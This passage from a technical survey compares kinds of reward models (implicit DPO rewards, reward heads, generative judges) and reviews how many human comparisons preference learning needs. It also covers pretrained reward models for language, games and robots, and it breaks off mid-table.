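A language model can also act as a reward model without a head. The method follows from the KL penalty. Suppose a policy starts as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and has to maximise its reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues give the best possible policy as

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

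$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The remaining term is an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely the trained model is to produce a response than the original model was. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has become 20 times as likely has an implicit reward of $0.1 \times \ln 20$, or about 0.30. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trained a language model directly on comparisons. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), produces one model that is both a policy and an implicit reward model.

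Implicit rewards usually rank new responses less accurately than a reward head does, even when both are trained from the same base model with the same comparisons and loss. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) suggest this is because implicit rewards rely more on exact wording.

Suppose an implicit reward model is trained on one-word responses, with "Yes" labeled as better than "No". If the base model is frozen except for its output matrix, training changes only the matrix rows for "Yes" and "No". The rows for "Sure" and "Never" stay the same, so those two words receive equal rewards however long training continues. Razin and colleagues proved that accuracy on unseen one-word responses stays at exactly 50% in this setting.

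A reward head responds to embeddings instead of individual words. After a small training step, the score of a new response changes in proportion to

$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the embedding for "Sure" is close to the one for "Yes", raising the score of "Yes" also raises the score of "Sure". But with longer responses, raising the implicit reward of a chosen response can lower that of a paraphrase.

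In a simple experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained implicit reward models and models with a reward head to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the models with a reward head were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

They then tried real data with six base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, this time training all the weights:

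| Trained on | Tested on | Reward head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

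The reward head did better than implicit rewards when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, implicit rewards did better by 10 points, which the wording theory does not explain. When models trained on mathematics and code judged chat, both methods were close to guessing.

Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They used routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model judged proposed routes with 99.3% accuracy, against 98.0% for the reward head, yet it couldn't generate a single correct route. So an implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them.

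### Reward models that write a judgement

Generative reward models also keep the word-prediction layer, but they state their preference in text. *RightDiff* (2026) describes them as models that write a free-form judgement before stating a preference. Some first write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the task, and check the responses against it.

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward, which researchers can get from the probability the language model gives a particular token. They can ask the model whether a response is good and use the probability of "Yes", or show it two responses and use the probability of the token that names the better one. Razin and colleagues found that the "Yes" method shared the reward head's advantages over implicit rewards, so keeping the word-prediction layer does not by itself explain why implicit rewards do worse.

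*RRC* (2026) trained a generative reward model, which writes its judgement, and one with a scoring head from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the same preference data. The generative model was significantly better at ranking responses, but only marginally better as a source of scores for reinforcement learning. *RRC* attributes this difference to the training objective, which teaches a generative model to identify the better response, while a scoring head learns to output a usable score directly.

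*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges that reason before answering with judges that answer immediately, using 4-billion-parameter models for both judge and policy. Once trained, the immediate judge raised its policy to a peak Elo rating of 961. The reasoning judge's policy peaked at 803 and later fell to 501. In a separate test, the most accurate judge was not necessarily the best for training a policy.

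### Which forms lead in 2026

Models with a reward head and generative models are both competitive on accuracy, and which type scores higher depends on the models a study includes. In results that Malik and colleagues published in mid-2025, Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward head, scored highest, at 84.1. The next two were generative judges with 72 and 70 billion parameters, which scored 82.1 and 80.5.

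The same Skywork model was still strong a year later. *Skill-RM* (2026) gives these averages over three benchmarks for existing models:

| Reward model | Type | Parameters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama) | Reward head | 8 billion | 85.6 |
| Auto-Rubric | Generative, with rubrics | 32 billion | 83.8 |
| RRM | Generative, with reasoning | 32 billion | 77.2 |
| INF-ORM | Reward head | 70 billion | 74.0 |
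| RM-R1 | Generative, with reasoning | 32 billion | 70.4 |

Newer generative models may have overtaken models with reward heads, but some of the comparisons use older reward-head models. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a generative model to write good rubrics and judge each criterion well, instead of rewarding only the final verdict. Its 8-billion-parameter version had the highest average on RewardBench and RM-Bench among the models tested. The reward-head models in that test included a 2024 Skywork model that scored 67.3 on RM-Bench. *Skill-RM* reports a score of 92.8 on the same benchmark for the newer Skywork-Reward-V2. *RightDiff* also leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, and its four reward-head models date from 2024 and 2025.

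Model size may also affect which type does better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models with reward heads did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little even at 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. *RRC* found generative models ahead at only 3 billion, in a better-controlled comparison where both models had the same starting point and training data. Regardless of size, a reward head needs less computation because it takes one pass through the response, while a generative model needs another pass for every token of its judgement.

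Implicit reward models are less common in these comparisons. *RMGAP* (2026) evaluates 24 model configurations, of which only two are implicit reward models. Both are chat models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

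## How many comparisons each kind needs

The control experiments of 2017 used 700 human labels for each MuJoCo task and 5,500 for each Atari game. For language, Ziegler and colleagues used between 5,000 and 60,000 with a pretrained model. The tasks were too different for these counts to show much about the effect of pretraining. On any given task, a pretrained model should need fewer comparisons because it already computes many of the features that people's preferences depend on. It only has to learn from the comparisons how much each feature matters, while a network trained from scratch also has to learn the features themselves.

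### Learning weights for existing features

Training only the reward head is, as explained earlier, logistic regression on feature differences. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed how quickly this kind of learning improves. They assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of the same $d$ features that the head receives. Write $\Delta\phi_i$ for the difference in features between the two responses in comparison $i$, $\theta^*$ for the true weights, and $\hat\theta$ for the weights fitted to $n$ comparisons. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

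$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat\theta-\theta^{*})\cdot\Delta\phi_i\big)^2}\;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the typical error in the predicted score gap for a labelled pair. The right side scales roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features doubles the comparisons needed for the same error. The constant $C$ grows with the size of the scores, because when one response is so much better that nearly everyone picks it, the label gives little information about the exact gap.

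Suppose the two responses in each pair differ by 1, in a random direction, on each of $d$ unrelated features. People care only about one feature, cheerfulness, which has a true weight of 1, so they pick the more cheerful response 73% of the time. The reward model starts with no information about which feature matters, so all $d$ weights have to be estimated. When the number of labeled pairs $n$ is large enough, the standard formula for logistic regression gives a typical error of $\sqrt{d/(0.197\,n)}$, where 0.197 is 0.73 × 0.27.

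| Features | Comparisons for an error of 0.23 | Comparisons for an error of 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,280 | 128,000 | 512,000 |

With an error of 0.23, the model would typically predict 68% or 77% for a preference that really holds 73% of the time. Careless labelling increases all these numbers. If labellers pick the wrong response at random in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, a comparison of two closely matched responses carries only $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ as much information. Mistakes in 10% of cases raise the number of labels needed by about half, and mistakes in 25% quadruple it.

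The last row of the table uses GPT-2's embedding size and gives 128,000 comparisons, far more than the 5,000 that were enough to teach GPT-2 a style. The table's figure is too high because the example spreads the differences evenly over all the features. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, and Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful text usually lie on a low-dimensional surface. A single training pass at a low learning rate also changes the weights mostly along the directions with the most variation. The effective number of features is therefore well below 1,280.

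Without the cheerfulness feature, a model that sees only the words and has one weight for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would need about 5 million comparisons by the same arithmetic. It would still misjudge "not happy" because it scores each word separately and adds the scores. A comparison that favours "delighted" also would not change its weight for "thrilled". Pretrained embeddings avoid this second problem, as in the earlier example of "Yes" and "Sure".

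The bound can't be used to estimate how many comparisons a neural network needs when it has to learn its own features. If each of the Atari network's 64,513 weights counted as a feature, the network should have learned almost nothing from 5,500 labels, yet it did well on several games. Its convolutional design and regularisation rule out many of the functions it could otherwise fit, so learning from scratch takes fewer comparisons than a count of weights suggests.

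The bound also covers only the kinds of difference that appear in the labelled pairs. If no pair differs in politeness, the labels carry no information about the weight on politeness. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible actions in which a policy that always takes the highest-scoring action stays at least 0.1 below the best achievable reward on average, however many labels it gets. Their analysis also suggests saving labels by asking people about pairs whose feature differences were poorly covered by earlier comparisons.

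### Style is cheap, summarisation less so

Ziegler and colleagues trained policies to continue excerpts from books, either cheerfully or with vivid description. They tested the policies by generating continuations of 1,024 excerpts and having three labellers vote on each. Policies trained with 5,000 labels beat the original language model 88% of the time on cheerfulness and 86% on description. Against policies trained with 20,000 labels, they won 48% and 47% of the time. Results with 10,000 labels were similar, and they got worse only below 5,000. The description policy trained with 2,500 labels did badly, but the team attributed this to randomness in the policy's training.

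Style probably needs so few labels because the base model already represents it. For example, knowing whether a reviewer liked a film helps a model predict the next word of the review. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2017 result from Alec Radford's group at OpenAI that models trained only to predict text can learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. In terms of the bound, the reward model mostly had to learn one direction that the base model already represented.

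The number of labels needed also depends on the standard the policy has to meet. In a separate test, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews and used a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The policy needed 20,000 to 60,000 simulated labels to do nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score. Matching a specific scoring function is harder than writing something that people find cheerful, though the smaller model may also have increased the number of labels needed.

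The summarisation experiments used 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels. The next table gives the share of documents on which labellers preferred the 60,000-label policy.

| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |
| Policy trained with 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |

The four numbers are not all above 50%, so more labels did not reliably help. ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap with a human-written summary, are also inconclusive. As labels increased, the average score rose from 10.1 to 11.0 to 11.2 on Reddit posts, but went from 29.6 to 27.0 to 28.7 on news articles. Repeating these runs with human labellers was expensive, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that results varied considerably between runs.

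The labels may have been part of the problem. The policies trained on 60,000 labels copied most of their sentences whole from the source, and labellers preferred their summaries even to ones written by people. The team suspects that some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. More labels of this kind would make the reward model better at predicting that shortcut, but no closer to what the researchers wanted.

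### A direct test of text encoders

The language results so far all come from pretrained models, so they don't show how a model without pretraining would have done. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) came closer to testing this in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. They trained reward models on about 64% of a set of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, with each summary rated for quality by five people. One model took its features from BERT, a pretrained language model, which they kept frozen. Two others used smaller encoders, one based on a convolutional network and the other on PMeans, which averages word vectors.

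The table gives the rank correlation between the learned reward and human ratings on held-out summaries, where 1 is perfect agreement. All the models in the table learned from pairs using the Bradley–Terry loss.

| Encoder | Small network on top | Similarity formula on top |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, frozen | 0.505 | 0.325 |
| PMeans | 0.354 | 0.370 |
| Convolutional | 0.318 | 0.396 |

BERT's features gave by far the best results when a small network on top produced the score. But BERT came last when the score came from a fixed formula, which used cosine similarity to reward a summary for having sentences similar to those in the article and penalise it for repeating itself. Cosine similarity compares whole embeddings, so the model can't easily pick out the few directions that matter for quality. Good features therefore reduce the number of labels needed only if the layers on top can learn how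 much weight to give each feature.

The smaller encoders were partly pretrained too, because they started from GloVe word vectors, which had already been trained on a large body of text. BERT also had a different architecture and a wider network on top. The experiment supports the claim that richer pretrained features help with a couple of thousand rated examples, but the gap between 0.35 and 0.51 doesn't measure the effect of pretraining alone. The larger 2025 studies described below don't measure it either, because all their models start from pretrained weights.

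### Pretraining measured in units of data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did train the same architectures with and without pretraining, although their task was predicting Python code, not preferences. They asked how much extra Python a model trained from scratch would need to match a model of the same size that had first trained on English text. They called this amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$. When data was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

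$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and $N$ is the number of parameters. For transfer from English to Python, $k$ was 19,000, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38.

In one example, a model with 40 million parameters was pretrained and then trained on 300,000 characters of Python. To do as well from scratch, it would have needed about 1,000 times as much additional Python, though the fitted formula gives a multiplier of about 470. The multiplier falls as the amount of real data grows. With ten times as much Python, the formula gives about 72.

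Pretraining can even hurt performance. Models with only a million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained, once they had more than 100 million characters of Python to train on. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and suggest that the pretrained weights were a bad starting point that the small models had trouble recovering from.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) prefers to write the loss directly in terms of the amount of pretraining $p$ and the amount of fine-tuning data $f$:

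$$L = (G + A\,p^{-\alpha})\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

The other letters are constants fitted to the data, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are different from those above. Setting this loss equal to the loss without pretraining gives a multiplier of $\big((G+A)/(G+A\,p^{-\alpha})\big)^{1/\beta}$. This multiplier doesn't depend on $f$, whereas under the earlier formula pretraining is worth proportionally less to someone who already has a lot of data. The new multiplier also has a ceiling if $G$ is above zero, because more pretraining shrinks only the term with $A$.

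Neither multiplier applies directly to comparisons. Hernandez and colleagues tested only next-token prediction on Python, and say it is unclear how far their findings apply to supervised or reinforcement learning. Their work makes it plausible that pretraining greatly reduces the number of preference labels needed, particularly for small datasets. But a factor of 1,000 for code doesn't mean that a reward network trained from scratch would need 5 million comparisons to match a pretrained model trained on 5,000.

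### Pretraining on public preferences

Predicting text gives a model useful features but doesn't teach it to output a score. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a stage to teach this between ordinary pretraining and training on the final comparisons. It used about 8 million pairs of texts from public sources. About 5.8 million were pairs of Stack Exchange answers and 1.1 million were pairs of Reddit comments, both ordered by votes. The other 1.4 million were pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism.

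They tried this on seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, each pretrained on 400 billion tokens of text. They then fine-tuned each model on seven smaller datasets and measured its accuracy on held-out pairs. One dataset had human preferences between summaries, one was about common-sense endings to short descriptions, and five covered ethical judgements.

With 500 fine-tuning pairs, preference pretraining substantially improved average accuracy for models above about a billion parameters, but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the larger models still benefited, but by less. This fits the idea that preference pretraining replaces some of the final comparisons, since what it teaches matters less when there are plenty of them. However, only the summarisation dataset closely resembles the comparisons used to train chat assistants, so the average may not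 predict how many fewer comparisons they would need.

Surprisingly, the extra stage helped more when it used good-or-bad labels instead of rankings. Askell and colleagues first trained on rankings, where text A should score higher than text B. They then converted each ranked pair into two pairs, one for each text. A labeled "good" should score higher than A labeled "bad", and B labeled "bad" should score higher than B labeled "good". With 500 fine-tuning pairs, accuracy was about 5% higher after this binary version than after the ranked one, and with 5,000 it was 2% higher.

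They think this is because rankings train the model on too specific an ordering. If Stack Exchange voters rank answers differently from the people who label the final comparisons, the model has to unlearn the voters' ranking before it can learn the new one. It has less to unlearn if it was trained only on a rough division into good and bad answers.

A test of this explanation used a random ranking of 676 two-letter symbols and four copies of it, altered by 10, 40, 160 and 640 random swaps. Models trained first on one of the copies and then on the original ranking. They needed more comparisons in the second stage when the copy had more swaps, and after the most scrambled copy they learned more slowly than with no preference pretraining. A simple split into a good half and a bad half worked about as well as a moderately scrambled ranking. Such a split is therefore a safe choice when nobody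 knows how closely the public preferences will match the final ones, but a closely matching ranking would be better.

The models also had to keep predicting text during the extra stage. Without this, preference pretraining helped when there were very few final comparisons, but with more of them it did worse than skipping the stage. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on preferences learns trivial cues, such as the length of a text, and that predicting text forces it to keep more substantial features.

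### Larger preference pretraining in 2025

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) later worked at a much larger scale, training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. It then fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on three ordinary preference datasets and compared them with models that had skipped the Stack Exchange training. The following table shows the results for the 72-billion-parameter model. "Checkable answers" is the average accuracy over eight tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, while "human preference" is accuracy at predicting votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat models.

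| Fine-tuning comparisons | Checkable answers, without forum data | With forum data | Human preference, without forum data | With forum data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 69.7 | 74.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| 100,000 | 72.2 | 75.5 | 65.1 | 66.9 |
| 800,000 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 68.1 | 68.9 |

On checkable answers, the gain from forum data falls from 5.2 points with 7,000 comparisons to 0.8 with 800,000. The model with forum data and 7,000 comparisons beats the version with 100,000 comparisons and no forum data on both measures, but it remains behind the version with 800,000. These results show that existing votes can replace many new comparisons, but not exactly how many, because the datasets also differ in quality and in how their labels were made.

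Training on more forum votes steadily improved the 72-billion-parameter model on tests of correctness and on tests with deliberately flawed answers, but it didn't improve any of the models on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement partly to style, because the models came to rely less on length and formatting as training went on, while some of the raters behind those tests favored longer answers.

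Their training curves also show that a few comparisons are enough to learn that longer answers tend to win, but even a pretrained model needs many more to learn when they shouldn't. Early on, the model correctly ranked 82% of forum pairs in which the better answer was longer, but only 57% of those in which it was shorter. The first figure then stayed about level, while the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

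Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, used no human preferences in the extra stage. Their method, POLAR, takes three continuations of the same text, two written by one language model and the third by another, and trains the reward model to give a higher score to the two from the same model. This stage used 3.6 trillion tokens of text from 184 models and training checkpoints. The reward model then trained on 150,000 examples in which people had ranked three responses. In use, it scores a response by how well the response matches a reference answer.

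The team trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model against several reward models to test what each part contributed. Before this training, the chat model averaged 56.5 across 20 benchmarks.

| How the reward model was trained | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Human rankings only, no reference answers | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human rankings only, with reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 |
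| POLAR pretraining, then human rankings, with reference answers | 62.6 | 63.2 |

The label-free stage added 3.1 points for the smaller reward model and 2.4 for the larger. Reward models that skipped it were still competitive at predicting human preferences, so 150,000 examples looked like enough for prediction, but not for training a policy on the scores. The number of comparisons a reward model needs can therefore depend on whether the goal is to predict people's choices or to train a good policy.

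POLAR uses more computation to reduce the need for human labelling. For the larger model, the extra training stage used 912 GPUs for 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning on the human rankings took 8 GPU-hours.

### What one label costs

The number of labels also doesn't measure how much work each one takes. Labellers in the control experiments needed only a few seconds per label, but those in Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiments had to read up to 500 tokens of a post or article and then four summaries of 55 to 75 tokens each.

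The rough estimates below assume four seconds per pair of clips, three-quarters of a word per token, and a reading speed of 240 words per minute. They also assume that every post or article is full length, and they don't include time for thinking about the texts.

| Task | Labels | Time per label | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 700 | 4 seconds | 45 minutes |
| Atari, per game | 5,500 | 4 seconds | 6 hours |
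| Style | 5,000 | 25 seconds | 35 hours |
| Summarisation | 60,000 | 2.4 minutes | 2,400 hours |

By this estimate, style took about as many labels as an Atari game but nearly six times as much work. A label that picks between two clips conveys at most one bit of information, while one that picks the best of four settles three pairwise comparisons and conveys at most two bits.

In practice, noise considerably reduces the information in the labels. When choosing one of four texts, the researchers and their hired labellers agreed 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries, compared with 25% by chance. Ziegler and colleagues also sent 5% of their questions to five labellers each and counted every answer, so their 60,000 labels cover about 50,000 different questions. Böhm and colleagues used 2,500 rated summaries, but each rating is an average of five people's judgements, so they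 collected 12,500 judgements in total.

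## Pretrained reward models in games and robotics

Pretraining reduces the number of comparisons a reward model needs for text, but text may be a special case because people write so much about what they like and dislike. Some researchers have also used pretrained reward models for games and robots, where the tasks are closer to those studied in 2017. Their results range from almost no benefit to a twentyfold reduction in the number of labels needed.

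### Early attempts on Atari

Ibarz and colleagues tried several versions of this in 2018 and listed them in an appendix of unsuccessful ideas. Layers from a CIFAR image classifier gave, at best, the slight gains on a few games described earlier. CIFAR's photographs are a poor match for the grey images of simple shapes that an Atari reward model receives. A classifier also learns to give a truck the same label wherever it appears, whereas an Atari reward model often has to detect exactly where a shape is and which way it is moving.

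Ibarz and colleagues also tried to learn from unlabelled images of the game. A run lasted 50 million steps and the labelled clips covered at most 340,000 of them, so over 99% of the policy's experience had no label. They used a method that Antti Tarvainen and Harri Valpola published in 2017, which trains a network to agree with a running average of its own past versions on unlabelled examples. It saved few labels and made training less stable. Ibarz and colleagues could not tell whether the method was unsuited to Atari's graphics or to reward learning in general. One possible problem is that images that look almost the same should sometimes get very different rewards, such as when a ball just touches the paddle and when it just misses.

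### Sharing weights with the policy

On Atari, the policy and the reward model both have to learn to interpret the same screen, so Ibarz and colleagues tried sharing weights between the two networks and also copying weights from the policy to the reward model. Both methods made training unstable.

Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a single language model with two outputs, one for the policy and one for the reward. They hoped that sharing the network would reduce computation and that learning to generate text would improve the features used to predict reward. A reward model that kept improving alongside the policy might also be harder to exploit. Several attempts failed, which they attribute to having at most 60,000 labels while the policy trained on 2 million of its own texts, or about 33 per label. If the shared network trains on each label only once, the policy's updates can overwrite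 what it learned about predicting reward, but if it trains on the labels many times to keep up, it overfits them.

The standard method for language models instead copies the pretrained weights into two separate networks, the policy and the reward model, so training the policy doesn't change the reward model's weights.

Copying the weights also leaves two separate networks, so it is less clear why it failed on Atari. The appendix doesn't specify how often or at what stage the team copied them. One likely reason for the failure is that an Atari policy's weights held much less useful knowledge than GPT-2's. The policy was trained on between 12 and 84 minutes of recorded human play per game, and it learned everything else from the reward model's own rewards.

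### A reward model built on a game-playing agent

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) had far more human play to learn from in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*. They used Bleeding Edge, a team fighting game released for the Xbox in 2020. At the start of a match, players run across a small island to one of three jumppads that launch them onto the main map. The run takes a good player about 10 seconds. The researchers wanted an agent that would always choose one particular jumppad.

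They first trained a transformer with 103 million parameters to predict a human player's next button presses and joystick movements from the last 32 images, about three seconds of play. The training data was 9,875 hours of ordinary matches. At this stage, the agent reached a jumppad in 56% of attempts. They then trained it on 300 recordings of successful runs, 100 for each jumppad, which raised its success rate to 89%.

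To build a reward model, they froze this agent and fed it recordings of new attempts. A small trainable network turned the agent's internal features into one score for the whole attempt, much as a reward head scores a response. They compared this with a reward model that used random features, made by multiplying each image's pixels by a fixed random matrix.

| | Agent's features | Random features |
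|---|---|---|
| Source of the features at each step | Up to 32 images, processed by the frozen agent | One image, multiplied by a random matrix |
| Features per step | 1,024 | 512 |
| Trainable weights on top | About 340,000 | About 209,000 |

Simple rules produced the labels. Attempts that reached the chosen jumppad ranked above those that reached a different one, and attempts that reached none ranked last. Within each group, faster attempts ranked higher. The reward model was more accurate with the agent's features than with random ones at every number of comparisons tested. With about 100 comparisons, the reward model ranked over 90% of held-out pairs correctly, and with 500,000 it was right almost every time. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could label 100 pairs in under an hour.

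These 100 comparisons contain less information than 100 separate pairs would, because many of the labels follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. The team compared every attempt in a set with every other, so $n$ attempts gave up to $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, and 15 attempts were enough for 105. A full ranking of 15 attempts contains at most $\log_2(15!)$, or about 40 bits, while 105 unrelated comparisons could contain 105 bits. The result is therefore more impressive for how little behaviour the reward model needed to learn from.

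The reward model with random features gave erratic results. Its accuracy generally rose with more comparisons when the left jumppad was the target, but fell to about 20%, much worse than guessing, when the target was the right one. Jelley and colleagues think the model learned a misleading pattern. Of the successful runs to the right jumppad, 84% began at the same point, so the model may have learned to favour short runs from there wherever they ended. The reward model with the agent's features learned the intended preference from the same runs.

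This experiment probably overstates the pretrained model's advantage over an ordinary reward network trained from scratch. The random matrix processes one image at a time, has no convolutional layers, and stays fixed during training, whereas a network like the one used for Atari could have adjusted all its weights to the task. The labels also contained no human errors, and some were easy to predict without recognising anything in the game, because the software padded short recordings with black images at the end. These images show how long the attempt took, which decides the winner within each group. The experiment also tested only one kind of task, on an island that appeared throughout the pretraining data.

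Pretraining the policy can also make the comparisons more useful. The pretrained agent reached the left jumppad in over 30% of attempts, while an agent of the same size trained only on the 300 successful recordings reached it in fewer than 10%. A person labelling the behaviour of the agent without pretraining would have to watch many more attempts to see the same number of successes.

### Pretraining on earlier robot tasks

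Pretraining can also reduce the number of labels needed when the reward network takes the simulator's state as input and doesn't have to learn to process images. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) used the same small network design as PEBBLE and pretrained it on comparisons from other tasks.

The pretraining data came from ten robot-arm tasks in the Meta-World simulator, each with 25 variations that changed where objects started and where they had to end up. Each variation had 6,000 simulated comparisons, for a total of 1.5 million.

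A single reward function can't fit all these tasks, because they conflict. A clip of a window closing is good if the task is to close it and bad if the task is to open it. Hejna and Sadigh therefore used model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which searches for starting weights that adapt quickly to any of the tasks:

$$\min_{\psi} \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big)$$

Here $\psi$ is the starting weights, $D_i$ is the set of comparisons for one variation, $L$ is the Bradley–Terry loss, and $\alpha$ is the size of a training step. The formula measures the loss after one training step on each variation, so the starting weights can do badly on all of them as long as a little training fixes that.

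They tested the result on six new tasks, with a twentieth of the largest number of comparisons used for PEBBLE.

| New task | Comparisons with pretraining | PEBBLE's largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Close a window | 200 | 4,000 |
| Close a door | 200 | 4,000 |
| Unlock a door | 500 | 10,000 |
| Press a button | 500 | 10,000 |
| Open a drawer | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Sweep a block into a hole | 2,500 | 50,000 |

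With these fewer labels, the pretrained reward model led to success rates near 100% on almost all the tasks. On every task except pressing the button, the policy eventually matched one trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, which starts its reward networks from random weights, could not learn a useful policy from so few labels.

This is close to a fair test of pretraining, because the network design and the policy's training algorithm were the same. But the full method also changes how the reward model learns from new labels. Whenever new comparisons arrive, it goes back to the pretrained weights and adapts them again using all the comparisons so far, much as Ziegler's team went back to GPT-2. Hejna and Sadigh also tried starting from the pretrained weights and then training in PEBBLE's usual way. This generally beat PEBBLE but did worse than the full method, so the better starting weights account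 for only part of the improvement.

The smaller budgets saved about 93,000 comparisons across the six tasks, while pretraining used 16 times that many. The trade was worthwhile because the pretraining labels came from existing reward formulas and took no human time. If a robot had no earlier tasks with known rewards, someone would first have to find another source of comparisons.

Smaller budgets also made it practical to use a human labeller. With 64 comparisons from one experienced user, the pretrained method taught the simulated arm to close a window, while PEBBLE failed completely. On the robot-arm tasks, the user skipped fewer pairs and made fewer mistakes with the pretrained method, probably because its reward model sent the arm towards the objects early in training, which made the clips easier to tell apart. However, each method had only two runs per task.

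The policies were trained in simulation with simulated labels, then tested on a real robot arm. The pretrained method ended closer to the target than PEBBLE in all four tests. In one block-pushing test, its average distance from the target was 5.6 cm, compared with 17.3 cm for PEBBLE. But none of its averages met the researchers' threshold for success, which was 5 cm for pushing and 2.5 cm for reaching.

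### Vision-language models as labellers and reward models

Developers of a new robot may not have comparisons from similar tasks, but they can use a general vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images or video). It can, for example, replace the human labeller. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave pairs of images and a sentence describing the goal to models such as GPT-4V and Gemini. The vision-language model first analysed in writing how well each image met the goal, then chose the better image or reported no clear difference. The researchers used these choices to train a reward network with random starting weights, following PEBBLE's procedure.

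RL-VLM-F uses a pretrained vision-language model only to label comparisons, so the reward network still has to learn vision from scratch. The number of comparisons matters less because no person has to label them. The method produced successful policies on simulated tasks such as opening a drawer, folding cloth and straightening a rope.

Wang and colleagues also tried more direct ways of using pretrained models, which generally worked less well. One used CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and took the similarity between the camera image and the goal sentence as the reward. Another had the vision-language model score each image from 0 to 1, then trained a reward network to reproduce the scores. The scoring result suggests that comparisons are more reliable than scores for machine labellers as well as for people. The CLIP result is harder to interpret because CLIP is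 also older and less capable than GPT-4V.

In 2026, several groups trained vision-language models to be reward models themselves. For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL to grade videos of robots from 1 to 5 for progress on a task. They froze the vision layers and trained the rest on about 45,000 examples labeled with grades instead of comparisons. Training reduced the average error from 1.03 to 0.85 grades for the smaller model and from 0.89 to 0.67 for the larger one.

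The 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest error of the 22 tested, slightly ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69. The competing models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Accuracy varied a lot between robots. On recordings of one two-armed robot, RoboReward's best model was off by 1.39 grades on average.

Lee and colleagues then used the 8-billion-parameter model to train a real robot arm on two tasks and compared it with human rewards and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

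| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
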